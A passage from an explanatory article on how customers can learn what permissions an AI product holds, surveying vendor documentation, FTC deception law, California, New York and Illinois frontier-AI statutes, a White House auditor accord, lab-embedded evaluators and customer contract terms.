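Customers have less access than anyone inside the company, and most of the new AI laws weren't written with product permissions in mind.

#### Product documentation

Published documentation shows permissions directly, if the vendor keeps it up to date. A customer can save the page that lists what the assistant may do and compare it with next month's version. But the vendor chooses what to publish, and when ChatGPT's sandbox gained the ability to install packages, OpenAI's release notes had no entry for it. A customer of the building assistant has a better source in its own control system, which lists the vendor account's permissions and logs every command the account sends.

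#### Consumer-protection law

US law prohibits deceptive business practices, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company whose false or misleading claim would matter to a reasonable customer. This prohibition covers any change in permissions that makes an advertised limit untrue, regardless of the company's size or the computing power behind the model.

The FTC has already brought a case over a claim about a product's architecture. In 2020 it alleged that the video-calling company Zoom had advertised end-to-end encryption for years while keeping keys that could have let it access customers' meetings. Zoom settled, agreeing to review software updates for security flaws and to have an outside assessor examine its security programme every two years.

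Legal enforcement usually comes long after a claim has become false. The law also gives cautious lawyers a reason to remove precise claims from the website, because a vendor that promises only "industry-leading safeguards" is much harder to catch in a false claim than one that publishes the five-part heating rule. Customers can counter this by refusing to buy on the basis of vague promises.

#### State laws on frontier developers

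California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies mainly to companies that train the most powerful models. Large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this risk by harms such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Developers must also report critical safety incidents, generally within 15 days. The law protects certain employees who disclose serious dangers.

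SB 53 requires a new transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. Connecting an unchanged model to a customer's email would not obviously count as either. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and about compliance with the developer's framework, so it could apply to a new permission, such as email access, if the framework relied on the model not having it. Otherwise, the law covers the framework and not the model's permissions.

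New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to a November summary in The Paypers, it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. These requirements also apply at the level of the developer. A regulator might learn about a dangerous permission from an incident report, but only after the incident.

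Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits start in 2028. An auditor can test whether a company follows its framework, which someone who only reads the framework cannot do. Whether the audit covers a product's permissions will depend largely on whether the framework contains any claims about them. Because the audits are annual, a permission added in February could also go unexamined until the following winter.

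#### Auditors under the White House accord

Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The agreement implements a voluntary accord they signed with President Trump in September. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

Whether the auditors look at product permissions will depend on those standards. "Internal controls" could easily include who may give a model a new credential and who has to sign off on it, but it could also mean only controls on training and releasing models. For now the accord commits the companies to having auditors, but a customer can't infer from it that anyone has checked a particular connector.

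#### Evaluators inside the laboratories

Anthropic announced in October that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to what employees have. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays.

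These evaluators are the outsiders best placed to notice a permission that no release note mentions, but having access does not oblige them to look for one. The arrangements cover the developers' models and safety practices in general, and neither company has promised a review each time a product gains a tool. The evaluators cannot veto a release. Their influence comes from what they can publish, and a public report is harder to ignore than an internal memo like Pierson's.

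#### What a smaller vendor can offer

The state laws, the accord and the embedded evaluators all concern companies that develop frontier models. The building assistant's vendor buys its model from one of these companies, so its customers can learn almost nothing about the heating from these checks.

The vendor could instead offer customers a contract that includes the five-part rule, promises 30 days' notice before any product account gains write access, and lets each customer run the forbidden-write test on its own site. The contract would also let a customer leave without penalty if the vendor breaks the rule or changes it in a way the customer won't accept. A landlord with 40 buildings can probably negotiate such terms, but someone who uses a free chatbot can't and has to rely on the FTC, journalists, and programmers who notice an unfamiliar tool in an activity log.
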